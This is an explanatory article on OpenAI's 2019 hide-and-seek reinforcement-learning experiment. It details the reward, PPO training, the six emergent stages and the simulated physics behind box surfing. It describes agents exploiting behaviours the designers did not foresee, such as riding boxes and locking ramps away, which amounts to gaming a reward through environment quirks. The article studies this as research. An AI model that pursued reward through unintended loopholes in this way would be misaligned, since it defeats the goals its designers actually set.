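# Box surfing, ramp launching and out-of-bounds exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment

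## The hide-and-seek game and how its agents were trained

In September 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which teams of agents, simple simulated bodies controlled by neural networks, learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders had to stay out of sight, and the seekers had to keep a hider in view. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls. Both teams also found ways to win that OpenAI's researchers had not foreseen. Seekers rode across the floor on boxes and flew off ramps, while hiders pushed ramps out of the arena or kept running away indefinitely.

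*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) investigates whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* notes that other researchers had studied tool use in agents mostly by making it the goal. In hide-and-seek, the goal is hiding and finding, and a box or a ramp matters only if it helps with that.

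Competition saves designers the work of building harder tasks. An agent that trains alone stops learning once it has mastered its task, so designers have to build a harder one to make it more capable. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this limit with a one-player version of the board game Go. The player tries to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones, and has nothing left to learn after discovering that the best plan is to line the edge. The two-player game, in which an opponent places white stones on the same board, has occupied people for millennia.

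OpenAI already had some evidence that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment in which it takes place. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), agents competing in simple simulated arenas learned to run, block, duck, tackle and kick. Igor Mordatch worked on both that project and the hide-and-seek one. The earlier skills mostly involved controlling the agent's own body, while hide-and-seek also gave agents loose objects to move around.

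### The arena and what the agents can do in it

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how simulated bodies move and collide. The play area is a square 18 metres on a side. Each game, or episode, has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly laid-out walls. Because the layout changes each episode, an agent gains little from memorising a good hiding place and has to learn methods that work in many different arenas.

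Agents can move the boxes and ramps but not the walls. Quanta's account lists walls among the movable objects, probably because some of the boxes are long and thin and look like loose wall panels. The boxes are too tall for an agent to climb unaided, so a ramp is the only ordinary way up. The physics engine treats the agents as spheres, and the round-eyed cartoon figures in OpenAI's videos are decorative.

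Each agent receives a list of numbers, rather than an image, giving the positions and velocities of objects and other agents and the sizes of the boxes. The list omits anything behind a wall or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. Each agent also has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body, which measure the distance to the nearest surface, like lidar. Each agent acts only on its own observations and its own memory of the episode so far, with no access to its teammates'.

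An agent has three kinds of action, and it can use all of them in the same time step:

- It can move, by applying a force to its own body in any horizontal direction and a torque that turns it.
- It can grab, which ties it to the nearest object within reach for as long as it holds the action.
- It can lock an object, which fixes the object in place until an agent on the same team unlocks it.

Agents can grab and lock only objects close in front of them. Both teams have the same actions, but locking favours the hiders because they move first. An episode lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move during the first 96, called the preparation phase. Anything the hiders lock in that phase stays locked for the rest of the episode unless the hiders unlock it.

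### The reward

Agents receive no reward during the preparation phase. On every step after that, each hider receives +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while each seeker receives the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

The arithmetic of one episode is simple. The 96 steps of preparation leave 144 that count. If a seeker has at least one hider in view on *k* of those steps, the hiders' total is

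$$(144 - k) - k = 144 - 2k$$

and the seekers' total is the same number with its sign reversed. Hiders whom no seeker ever sees finish with +144. If a seeker sees one of them for 44 steps, the team collects 100 points and loses 44, for a total of +56. At 72 steps in view the two teams draw level at zero.

Each team shares one reward, so two hidden hiders gain nothing if a seeker can see the third, and the penalty is the same whether seekers see one hider or all of them. The game continues after a hider is seen. Being seen for one step changes the hiders' total by only two points, so a seeker has to find a hider and then keep it in view. Quanta's summary describes a different rule, under which seekers lose a point if they have found nobody "by the end of the round" and a single glimpse would decide the game.

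The reward is also delayed: a hider that drags boxes into place during the preparation phase benefits only later, on steps when a seeker would otherwise have seen a hider.

Most importantly, agents were not rewarded for using objects. OpenAI stressed in its post announcing the work that they had no explicit incentive to touch a box, move a ramp or explore the arena. An agent could play for 240 steps without going near an object and lose no reward, provided it hid or sought well. Any use of objects therefore had to come out of the competition, including uses the designers would have preferred not to see, since the reward was the same whether an agent hid behind a box or by some other means.

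### How the agents learned

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a systematic form of trial and error. A neural network, called the policy, takes in what an agent senses and remembers, and outputs a probability for each available action. At first, these probabilities are close to arbitrary. After a large batch of play, the training program adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely, and those that led to less become less likely. The agents then play another batch with the adjusted network, and the process repeats.

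A second network, the value function, supplies the "expected" part by estimating how much reward is still to come from a given situation. During training, the OpenAI team let this network see the whole arena, including objects and agents hidden from view. This improves its estimates without giving the players unfair knowledge, because an agent needs only the policy network to play.

If the training program changes a policy too much based on one batch, it can ruin behaviour that was working. To avoid this, OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which it said at the algorithm's release had become its default method of reinforcement learning. PPO is still in use, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) says it stabilises training by limiting how much the policy can change in one update.

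The limit works through a ratio, *r*: the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. For each action in the batch, PPO tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\min\left(r\,\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

Here $\hat{A}$, the advantage, is an estimate of how much better or worse the action turned out than expected, and "clip" means that values of *r* outside the stated range are replaced by the nearest edge of the range. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and that a hider who grabbed a nearby box 10% of the time in some situation found that grabbing turned out better than expected. Raising the probability brings a gain up to 12%, but no further gain beyond that. If grabbing had turned out worse than expected, the gain from lowering the probability would stop at 8%.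 *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) says that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving *r* outside the range. The next batch starts from the new policy, so an action that keeps turning out well can still go from rare to routine in small steps.

If an odd movement near a wall happens to be followed by more reward than expected, the training program makes that movement more likely, whether the reward came from good play or from a flaw in the simulated physics. Nothing in this procedure refers to hide-and-seek or to what a ramp is for.

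The agents learned through self-play, in which they played against copies of themselves. In the experiments that Baker and colleagues report, all agents on both teams shared one set of network weights, but each acted separately on what it could sense. When the researchers gave each agent its own weights, the agents went through the same stages but needed more episodes.

Self-play gives each agent opponents of similar skill, so the opposition is, in the words of Leibo and colleagues, "neither too strong nor too weak". They also describe how players in a game like rock-paper-scissors can cycle through strategies, each beating the last, without making progress. Forgetting causes similar trouble, since a strategy that has died out can return once the players no longer remember how to beat it. One has to run a given game to find out whether it leads to anything new.

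Training took nearly 500 million games over five days, with about 4,000 in progress at any moment, according to figures that Bowen Baker, the project's lead researcher, gave the news site Inverse (Benson, 2019). At that rate, a whole episode takes around three and a half seconds. OpenAI also found that with the two smallest batch sizes it tried, 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth of the stages described below within the episodes allotted. With batches of 32,000 or more they did, and the larger batches got them there in less time, though not in many fewer episodes. With less computation, the researchers might have concluded that the game produced far fewer strategies.

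### The autocurriculum and the first four stages

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges so that each prepares the learner for the next. Leibo and colleagues coined the word "autocurriculum" for a series of tasks that competing agents create for each other. Whenever one side changes its strategy, the other side faces a new task.

Ramps are an example of this. While the hiders only run around on the floor, a seeker gains nothing by pushing a ramp, so training does not favour the habit. Once the hiders shut themselves behind boxes, the same push can be worth dozens of points. The rules and the reward are the same, but the ramp is now valuable because the opponents have changed. Leibo and colleagues call the result "exploration by exploitation", in which agents come to try new things by following reward, because what earns reward keeps changing.

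Baker and colleagues identify six successive strategies in training, which they call stages. The episode counts for the first four, as Quanta gives them, are approximate:

| Stage | What the agents do | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | Hiders run away and seekers pursue them | Early in training |
| 2. Shelters | Hiders enclose themselves with boxes and walls | About 25 million episodes |
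| 3. Ramp use | Seekers put a ramp against the shelter and climb in | About 75 million episodes later |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps away and lock them | About 10 million episodes later |

In stage 1 neither side does anything useful with the objects. Stage 2 begins when the hiders learn to build a closed shelter during the preparation phase. They drag boxes together, often against an existing wall, and lock them, so when the seekers are free to move, they can neither see into the shelter nor pull it apart. In stage 3 the seekers learn to push a ramp up to the edge of the shelter, climb it and drop inside. In stage 4 the hiders respond by moving the ramps to the far edges of the play area and locking them there before they finish the shelter. A single hider often has too little time to do everything, so, as the World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools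 and break the rules* (2019) describes, one deals with the ramps while the other prepares the shelter.

The seekers needed about 75 million episodes to learn to counter the shelter, while the hiders needed only 10 million to learn to counter the ramp. A likely reason is that the hiders already had most of the skills they needed, since moving and locking a ramp is much like moving and locking a box. The seekers had to find the right ramp, push it to the right spot, climb it and come down on the far side, with no reward for partial progress.

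The counts also vary between runs. When Baker and colleagues separately timed their standard set-up, stage 4 arrived after 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, rather than the 110 million episodes that the table adds up to.

Reward alone was not enough to tell the stages apart. One team's gain is always the other's loss, so if hiders and seekers improve at the same pace, their scores can stay flat while the play changes completely. OpenAI made this point about its own measurements. The researchers had to look at how the agents used the boxes and ramps.

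To test whether agents would build shelters without competition, OpenAI trained some with no opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely met, a method called count-based exploration. These agents moved the objects, but in a seemingly undirected way, and built nothing like a shelter. The comparison supports the claim that the shelters in hide-and-seek came from having someone to hide from, but it rests largely on how the behaviour looked to the researchers and covers only one family of alternatives to competition.

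It is less clear how much the agents had learned about tools in general. When OpenAI gave them new tasks with the same kinds of objects, they did better than untrained agents on many of them, but not by a wide margin. OpenAI thought their skills were too closely tied to the game for them to reuse easily. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the project, given what AI systems had already done in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

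### The quadrant variant

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler version of the game, called "quadrant", with one fixed room in a corner of the arena and ramps that the agents cannot lock. The hiders learn to block the doorways with boxes. Once the seekers start climbing in over the wall, the hiders also learn to drag the ramp into the room with them.

In the quadrant game the hiders take the ramp indoors, whereas in the main game they lock the ramps and leave them outside, where a seeker can still reach them. Press accounts often conflated the two versions. TechTalks' *What happens when AI plays hide-and-seek 500 million times* (2019) presents the quadrant game as the first phase of a single course of training, followed by a more open arena. The World Economic Forum's article describes hiders dealing with ramps by "either stealing them or locking them in place", as though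 both defences belonged to one game. In Quanta, a caption describing ramps inside the hiders' fort appears next to one describing them as locked.

According to Quanta, none of the first four stages surprised the researchers, and with the ramps locked away they suspected that no new strategies would emerge. They let the training continue, and the seekers eventually learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box, then move the box across the floor while standing on it.

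## How box surfing works

An agent box surfs by standing on a box, grabbing that same box and moving across the floor with it. When hiders lock the ramps at the far edges of the play area, seekers have nothing to climb near the shelter. A seeker can instead use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter while staying at the height of the shelter's walls.

### One episode, step by step

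*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* follows the trick through a single episode. During the preparation phase a lone hider locks both ramps, then shuts itself in behind two boxes and an interior wall. When the seeker is free to move, it does the following:

1. It grabs a square box that the hider has left unlocked and drags it over to one of the locked ramps.
2. It lets go of the box and runs up the ramp.
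3. From the top of the ramp it crosses onto the box.
4. It grabs the box again, this time from above, and pushes itself towards the shelter. The box slides along underneath it.
5. At the edge of the shelter it lets go and drops inside with the hider.

The seeker gets no reward for fetching the box or climbing the ramp, but it can gain a lot by getting into the shelter. If the seeker lands inside 50 steps after the preparation phase ends and keeps the hider in view for the remaining 94, the hider finishes with −44 instead of +144.

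In the paper's wording, the seeker "jumps" inside the shelter, but agents have no jump action. A jump here means running off an edge and landing on something else. Because agents can't jump upward, the seeker needs a ramp. Pushing horizontally against the side of a tall box only presses the agent into it, whereas on a slope part of the same push lifts the agent. Packt Hub's summary of the six stages leaves out the climb up the ramp, saying only that the seekers bring a box to the locked ramps and "then jump on top of the box".

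A locked ramp still works as a ramp because locking affects only an object's movement. In the physics engine, MuJoCo, a body can move relative to its surroundings only if it has joints. MuJoCo's documentation explains that a joint lets a body slide or turn relative to its parent, rather than fastening the two together. OpenAI's released code locks an object by narrowing the permitted range of each joint to the joint's current value. The code also brightens the object's colour, but changes nothing else. The ramp stays solid and sloped, and it may even be easier to climb because it can no longer slip.

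Even after the hiders locked the ramps, which Baker and colleagues describe as "seemingly removing the only tool the seekers have at their disposal", a seeker could still climb to wall height beside a locked ramp. It then needed only a way to stay at that height while crossing the floor.

### A push with nothing to push against

Box surfing depends on two rules of the simulated world. An agent can apply force to move itself whether or not it is on the ground, which Baker and colleagues give as the reason box surfing is possible. They add that if the agent is grabbing a box at the time, the box moves with it.

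People cannot move like this. A person walks by pushing backwards on the ground, which barely moves because it is part of the Earth. On a crate, the person's feet push back on the crate instead. If the person also holds on tightly, so that the two move as one, the forward push on the body and the backward push on the crate cancel:

$$(m_{\text{person}} + m_{\text{crate}})\,a = F - F = 0$$

A person riding on a crate can't move it steadily by pushing on it, however hard they push. They could move it in jerks, because friction with the floor holds the crate still during a slow movement and gives way during a sudden one. A smooth ride needs a force from outside the crate, which the rider could get by pulling on a rope tied to a wall.

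A simulated agent can always push against the fixed world, in any direction across the floor. In the released code, each agent has one sliding joint for its position along the length of the floor and another for its position across it. These joints let a body move relative to its parent, which for an agent is the fixed world. A push along either joint therefore acts between the agent and the world, so any recoil goes into the world, which cannot move, and none reaches the box.

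The push also works in mid-air, so a seeker that runs off the top of a ramp can keep steering and accelerating as it falls. This probably helps it land on a box that it would otherwise just miss.

MuJoCo correctly calculates how the agent and the box move under the force it is given, but no real walker could produce that force. Box surfing therefore doesn't require a physics engine error, unlike tricks that depend on miscalculated collisions.

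### Grabbing the box underfoot

The second rule is that grabbing an object fixes its position relative to the agent. The released code does this by switching on a weld, a constraint that holds two bodies in place relative to each other. Each agent has one weld, so it can hold only one object at a time. When the grab begins, the code records the offset between the agent and the object in all three dimensions, along with the angle between them, and the weld maintains both until the agent lets go. A box that was underneath the agent therefore stays underneath it.

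Whether a grab succeeds depends on distance. The code measures from the agent's centre to the nearest point of each object, rules out anything beyond a set reach (by default 1.7 times the box size), and attaches the agent to the closest object left. Because the agents are spheres, an agent touching a box has its centre one radius from the box's surface whether it is leaning against the side or resting on top, so the distance test gives the same result in both cases. The grab routine doesn't check what the agent is standing on.

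The grab routine does not check which way an agent is facing. The rule that agents can grab only what is in front of them, which on an ordinary reading would exclude a box underfoot, must therefore apply before the routine runs. A filter probably discards an agent's requests to grab objects it cannot see, just as the environment leaves those objects out of the agent's observations.

The released code for vision has two parts, and a box underfoot can pass both:

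- The cone test works on a flat floor plan. It compares the direction from the agent to the object with the direction in which the agent is facing, and ignores height.
- The line-of-sight test draws a straight line from the agent to the object and checks what the line hits first. From the top of a box, a line to the box's centre hits that same box immediately.

When a seeker has just stepped onto the near side of a box, the box's centre is still ahead of it as seen from above. The box therefore counts as in front of the seeker, even though it is underneath. The cone is 135 degrees wide, so the centre can be up to 67.5 degrees to either side. If the seeker walks past the centre, it would have to turn round before it could grab the box.

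A seeker will hardly ever be exactly over the centre of the box. If it is, the two points have the same horizontal position, so there is no direction from one to the other and the angle calculation divides zero by zero. The code replaces the invalid result with an angle of zero, which means straight ahead, so the box still passes the angle check. According to a comment beside that line, the programmers expected this only when an agent's position was compared with itself.

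The weld keeps the angle between the seeker and the box fixed, so a box that counts as in front of the seeker when the ride begins continues to count as in front. The seeker can push itself in any horizontal direction, so it does not have to face the way it is travelling. If it turns, the box turns with it.

### The forces during the ride

Three horizontal forces matter while a seeker surfs: its own push *F*, the force *T* that the weld passes from the seeker to the box, and friction between the box and the floor. The box carries the seeker's weight, so friction depends on both masses. With *μ* for the coefficient of friction, *g* for gravity and *a* for the acceleration the two bodies share, the balance for each body is:

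$$m_{\text{agent}}\,a = F - T$$

$$m_{\text{box}}\,a = T - \mu\,(m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}})\,g$$

Adding the two equations removes *T*, because the weld pulls the box forward exactly as hard as it holds the seeker back:

$$(m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}})\,a = F - \mu\,(m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}})\,g$$

Suppose a seeker and a box have a mass of 1 kg each, with a push of 12 newtons, a friction coefficient of 0.3 and gravity of 9.81 m/s². These values are assumed, not the game's settings, and the calculation leaves out tipping and any damping of the agent's movement. Friction cancels 0.3 × 2 × 9.81, or about 5.9 newtons, of the push. The remaining 6.1 newtons accelerate the combined 2 kg at about 3.1 m/s².

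The seeker has to keep pushing to keep the box moving. If it stops pushing at 3 m/s, friction slows the box at about 2.9 m/s² and brings it to rest within roughly 1.5 metres. The seeker can also use this to stop beside the shelter.

Surfing works only if the push exceeds the friction under the loaded box:

$$F > \mu\,(m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}})\,g$$

Gravity and friction settings can determine whether box surfing works. A related game built from the same released components has a default gravity of 50 m/s², about five times the Earth's, and a floor friction of 0.2. With those values, moving two 1 kg bodies would take more than 20 newtons, so the seeker's 12-newton push would not be enough.

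### What happens without the grab

Without the weld, the seeker could push the box only through friction with its top. In the example, this friction is at most 0.3 × 1 × 9.81, or about 2.9 newtons. The floor can resist with up to 5.9 newtons, so the box does not move. The seeker accelerates across the top at about 9.1 m/s² and runs off the edge. If it started half a metre from the edge, it would run off in a third of a second.

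If the top of the box is no rougher than the floor, a seeker standing on it cannot make it slide, however hard the seeker pushes and whatever the masses of the two. The maximum friction between the seeker and the box depends on the seeker's weight, while the maximum friction between the box and the floor depends on their combined weight. If the seeker and the box had equal mass, the top would have to be more than twice as rough as the floor for the box to slide.

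The weld has no such limit. In the example, it transmits 12 − 3.1 = 8.9 newtons to the box, about three times what friction could transmit. Box surfing also requires the seeker to stay on the box, and the weld stops it from sliding off.

### How surfing differs from dragging, pushing and ramp use

Dragging a box along the floor uses the same weld and the same push as surfing. If agents and boxes slide equally easily on the floor, the 12-newton agent would accelerate at 3.1 m/s² whether it is beside the box or on top of it, because the floor carries the same total weight. If agents slide more easily than boxes, dragging is faster because the agent's weight rests on its own low-friction body rather than on the box.

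In the code, box surfing is dragging a box while standing on top of it. Agents already had good reason to drag boxes, and the surfing sequence starts with an ordinary drag. A seeker cannot get over a wall by ordinary dragging, or by pushing a box (running into it from behind without grabbing it), because in both cases the seeker stays on the floor.

| Manoeuvre | Where the agent is while the object moves | What must be unlocked | How it helps a seeker enter a shelter |
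|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box | On the floor, behind the box | The box | The seeker stays at floor level |
| Dragging a box | On the floor, holding the box | The box | The seeker stays at floor level |
| Ramp use | On the floor, moving the ramp | The ramp | The seeker climbs at the shelter |
| Box surfing | On top of the box, holding it | The box | The seeker climbs elsewhere and rides to the shelter |

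To get over the wall by ramp, a seeker brings the ramp to the shelter and then climbs it. In box surfing, the seeker uses the ramp to climb onto a box and then rides the box to the shelter, so the ramp can stay wherever the hiders locked it. The hiders eventually responded by locking the spare boxes too. This prevents surfing because the box has to move, whereas a locked ramp can still be climbed. A seeker could still grab a locked box, but could not move it.

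### Rule changes that would have prevented it

The most obvious change is to let agents push themselves only while they are touching the floor. *F* would then be zero for an agent on top of a box, so a stationary box would stay where it was and a moving one would coast to a stop.

Letting agents propel themselves only while touching the floor would stop box surfing, but it could also ruin ramp use, which the designers intended. A seeker halfway up a ramp is not touching the floor, so it would have to coast up on the speed from its run-up. Even without friction, it would need to reach the ramp at 4.4 m/s to rise one metre.

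Letting agents push from any surface would make ramps climbable again, but it would also allow box surfing again, because the top of a box is a surface.

The simulation leaves out recoil. If it applied an equal and opposite push to whatever an agent was standing on, a surfing seeker's push would cancel, like that of the person on the crate. A seeker could still climb a locked ramp, since the ramp cannot recoil. An unlocked ramp might slide backwards if a seeker accelerated up it too hard, as a loose board can under someone's feet. That is more realistic, but it would make ramp use harder to learn. The simulation would also have to track what each agent was standing on at every step.

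A simpler change would be to switch off the grab's weld whenever an agent is not touching the floor. Hiders stand on the floor when they drag boxes to build, and seekers stand on it when they fetch ramps, so the earlier strategies would still work. A seeker could still climb from a ramp onto a box, but if it then tried to ride the box, the box would stay put, provided its top was no rougher than the floor.

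Limiting the agents' strength might also prevent surfing, but only within a narrow range, and the limit could easily make the rest of the game slow or impossible. Suppose agents slid across the floor without friction while boxes kept their coefficient of 0.3. With the same 1 kg masses, dragging a box would take just over 2.9 newtons and surfing on it just over 5.9, so an agent limited to 4 newtons could drag boxes but not surf. But it would accelerate a dragged box at only about 0.5 m/s², and from a standing start it could not climb even a frictionless ramp steeper than about 22 degrees.

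Teams of two or three seekers could get around even the change to the grab. One seeker could stand on the box without grabbing it while another dragged the box from the floor. With three bodies of 1 kg each and the original friction of 0.3 throughout, a 12-newton push from the dragging seeker would accelerate the group at about 1.1 m/s². The passenger would need about 1.1 newtons of friction to stay on, well below the 2.9 available, so it could reach the shelter at wall height.

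## How box surfing was discovered and countered

OpenAI's researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, but *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that the seekers began box surfing after about 380 million episodes. Quanta Magazine puts the start of box surfing at "almost 390 million" episodes and the hiders' response, surf defence, at 458 million.

| Stage | Total episodes | Episodes since the stage before | Approximate training time |
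|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Ramp defence | 110 million | 10 million | 28 hours |
| 5. Box surfing | 380 million | 270 million | 98 hours |
| 6. Surf defence | 458 million | 78 million | 118 hours |

The training times are estimates based on the pace of the run OpenAI timed (132.3 million episodes in 34 hours). The last is just under five days, which is consistent with the length of the whole run.

Box surfing took about two and a half times as long to emerge as all the earlier stages combined. A run stopped after two days would have shown only four stages.

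The order of the stages is much more certain than the exact episode counts, which deserve little weight. The timed run reached ramp defence a fifth later than the table lists. A similar delay would move the start of box surfing from 380 million episodes to 456 million, almost the count given for surf defence.

Baker told Benson, "we were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge", and told Quanta that the team was "definitely surprised". OpenAI wrote in its post about the work that it "did not know" its environment supported some of the six strategies.

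Surfing emerged in more than one training run. Baker and colleagues base their account of the main game on three independent runs. They also report all six stages in two versions of the game with one hider and one seeker.

### Why ramp defence made surfing worth learning

While the ramps were free, surfing had no advantage over ordinary ramp use. It requires a box, a second grab and a ride in addition to a ramp, so the seeker would have entered the shelter later and with more chances to fail.

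Once the hiders began defending against ramps by locking both far from a closed shelter, a seeker finished with −144 whatever it did on the floor. But if a seeker happened to end up on a box, drifted over to the shelter and had the hider in view for the last 60 steps, it would finish with 60 − 84 = −24, which is 120 points above the expected −144.

The hiders had also left spare boxes unlocked. The shelters in OpenAI's examples use only two or three of an episode's three to nine boxes. A spare box was harmless at stage 4, so hiders gained nothing by locking it.

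The most likely reason box surfing took 270 million episodes to emerge is that the seeker had to do several things in the right order before any of them earned a reward. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five steps in the surfing sequence had a 1-in-20 chance of following the one before it, the whole sequence would occur once in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, episodes. That is about 84 successful rides in 270 million episodes.

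Even those few rides would have been hard to learn from. OpenAI's training program drew on a buffer of 320,000 chunks of play, each ten time steps long, or about as much as one agent experiences in 13,000 episodes. At one success in 3.2 million, more than 99% of such buffers would contain no ride, and when one did, the clipping in PPO would limit how much the policy could change. The real odds are unknown and must have shifted as the seekers changed, but a trick can clearly be available for days of training before agents use it regularly.

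Two things probably helped the seekers discover box surfing. They had already learned to drag objects and run up ramps, so they were not starting from random movement. They also may not have needed to get all the way inside the hiders' shelter to earn reward. Quanta describes surfing as a double advantage because the seeker can move around and look over walls at the same time. If a seeker on a box can see a hider over the wall, it starts to collect reward before it drops in, so even a ride that stops a metre short earns some reward.

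### How the researchers could tell

The score was a poor indicator of these behaviors, so the OpenAI team tracked the objects. For each episode, they recorded the furthest any box and any ramp moved and how many of each ended up locked, with separate measurements for the preparation phase and the whole game.

Most stages clearly changed these figures. When the hiders started building, they moved and locked far more boxes during the preparation phase. When the seekers started using ramps, they moved the ramps more during the main phase. Box surfing had a smaller effect, which Baker and colleagues describe as "a slight increase" in box movement during the main phase. When the hiders then learned to defend against surfing, they locked more boxes during preparation.

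A slight increase in box movement could have many causes. A seeker that drags a box across the floor for no purpose moves it just as far as one that rides it. The researchers note that a measure of absolute movement leaves out direction, and that good statistics will become harder to design as environments grow. Somebody had to watch the games to learn that the seeker was on top of the box.

Baker and colleagues published videos and a snapshot-by-snapshot trace of a surfing episode, but do not describe how anyone first noticed surfing. The run lasted hundreds of millions of episodes, so a person who watched a thousand of them, evenly spaced, would see about one in every 500,000. The figure of 380 million therefore probably marks when surfing had become common, and the first successful ride may have come much earlier.

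OpenAI also further trained agents from each of the six stages on five separate tasks. One task was to find a box, lock it and return to the starting point. Agents from stage 6 did 20% better at this than agents from stage 1, and performance rose with every stage in between. On the tasks that involved building with boxes, the stage made no consistent difference, and agents from stage 1, which had not yet learned to use any object, did about as well as the rest. Learning to surf, or to stop a surfer, apparently did little to improve an agent's general skill with boxes, though the tests may not have revealed an improvement.

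### Surf defence and the shortage of time

In Baker and colleagues' example of surf defence, the hiders lock every ramp and box during the preparation phase, then build a shelter from three boxes before the phase ends. When the seekers are released, they cannot move any of the ramps or boxes.

The hiders took about 78 million episodes to learn to defend against box surfing, compared with 10 million for ramp defence, even though they already knew how to lock a box. One likely reason is that there are only two ramps but there can be half a dozen spare boxes, and a seeker needs only one to surf. Locking three out of four spare boxes at best makes the seeker travel further. Most of the gain comes from locking the last box, so the hiders got little reward for locking only some of them. They would also have had little incentive to defend against surfing at first, when few seekers could do it.

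The defence also takes a lot of time. In an episode with nine boxes, a lone hider has 96 steps to deal with eleven objects. That is fewer than nine steps for each, including the time spent running between them and building the shelter. Three hiders have 288 steps between them, or about 26 for each object.

During the preparation phase, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Larger teams do divide the work, as Baker and colleagues infer from these figures, but the third hider adds much less than the second. Part of the reason must be that the hiders run out of boxes.

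The same percentages give a rough estimate of how many boxes a lone hider leaves unlocked. If every number of boxes from three to nine is equally likely, the average episode has six, and a team of three can lock at most six on average. A lone hider locks fewer by a factor of 1.36, so it averages at most about 4.4 and leaves at least 1.6 unlocked. A team of two averages at most 5.5 and leaves at least half a box unlocked, so in many episodes a seeker can still find a box to ride.

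The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned surf defence. Baker and colleagues think the likely cause is that teams of one or two hiders often lack the time to lock every box. In those episodes the seekers could still surf, and they presumably kept getting better at it.

The researchers also put trained agents into arenas with more boxes than the agents had met in training, and the hiders' reward declined only slowly. This can be true even if hiders are short of time, when each extra box might be expected to hurt them. A hider that already leaves one box loose loses little by leaving two, since a surfer needs only one, and more boxes also mean more building material close at hand. A better test would be to lengthen the preparation phase and compare the hiders' reward for each team size. If the shortage of time is the right explanation, lone hiders should gain the most.

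After surf defence, Baker and colleagues wrote that the game "likely will not surpass the six modes" they had found. They may be right, since it is hard to see what a seeker could use once every ramp and box is locked. But the team had thought much the same about ramp defence. Training ended at nearly 500 million episodes, which left only about 40 million for a seventh stage to appear, whereas surfing had taken 270 million to appear after ramp defence.

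### What happened without walls

Baker and colleagues also tested how much the stages depended on variety in the arena. They simplified the game step by step, kept the batch size the same, and counted how many stages appeared:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
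| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

With random walls, the agents reached all six stages every time, even with one hider against one seeker. So neither surfing nor surf defence requires teamwork, although a lone hider presumably often fails to finish the defence.

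Removing the walls, with nothing else changed, reduced the number of stages in each of the first three settings. The number fell from six to four with full teams and from six to two with one agent on each side.

In two of the one-on-one games without walls, the hiders ran away and used boxes as moving shields. Carrying one box is much less work than building a shelter in the open, where a lone hider would have to close off every side with boxes within 96 steps. Next to an existing wall, it would need fewer boxes. But if nobody builds a shelter, the seekers have no use for a ramp, the hiders have no reason to lock the ramps, and surfing never becomes worthwhile.

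Full teams playing without walls got as far as ramp defence but not box surfing. This may be because a free-standing shelter takes so many boxes that few are left to surf on, or because the runs were too short. Baker and colleagues do not give the length of these runs, but a run of the main game that stopped at 300 million episodes would also have shown only four stages.

The experiment is better evidence that walls help new strategies to emerge than that randomisation does, though the researchers present it as evidence for randomisation. Removing the walls reduces variety, but it also removes something the agents can build against. Where the walls stayed, the agents lost no stages when the team size, the number of boxes and the box shapes were fixed. The only change to starting positions came in a game that had already dropped to two stages. Separating the two explanations would require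 a game with walls in the same place every time.

The quadrant game comes close, and play there did end at ramp defence, but it can't settle the question because the seekers had no chance to surf. With the boxes in the doorways and the ramp inside the room, the seekers outside had nothing to climb or ride.

OpenAI's account of a variant with food also doesn't mention surfing. Hiders could earn extra reward by eating food pellets while hidden. They learned to build their shelters around the food, and the agents went through four stages that ended with ramp defence.

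Baker and colleagues found that smaller changes could also drastically increase the number of episodes the agents needed. These included changing the minimum number of long, thin boxes and giving each agent its own lock instead of one that the whole team could undo. They do not say which of the six stages these changes delayed.

### Batch size and the value function

OpenAI's experiments on scale provide limited evidence about surfing because they all stop at ramp defence or earlier. The standard set-up used batches of 64,000 chunks and a network with 1.6 million parameters. The paper says that the runs with the two smallest batch sizes "never converged", while OpenAI's post says only that they did not reach stage 4 in the episodes allotted. The post's wording is safer because agents can stay at one stage for a long time before moving on.

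Nobody measured whether larger batches also bring surfing sooner. They might, since a larger batch is more likely to include a rare success. But we can't infer from a shorter training time to ramp defence how many of the following 270 million episodes a larger batch would save.

The value function, which estimates future reward, had a larger effect. When the researchers limited its input to what the agent itself could see, instead of the whole arena, the agents never got past stage 3 with the same amount of compute. The researchers therefore had to compare the two versions by how long each took to reach stage 3.

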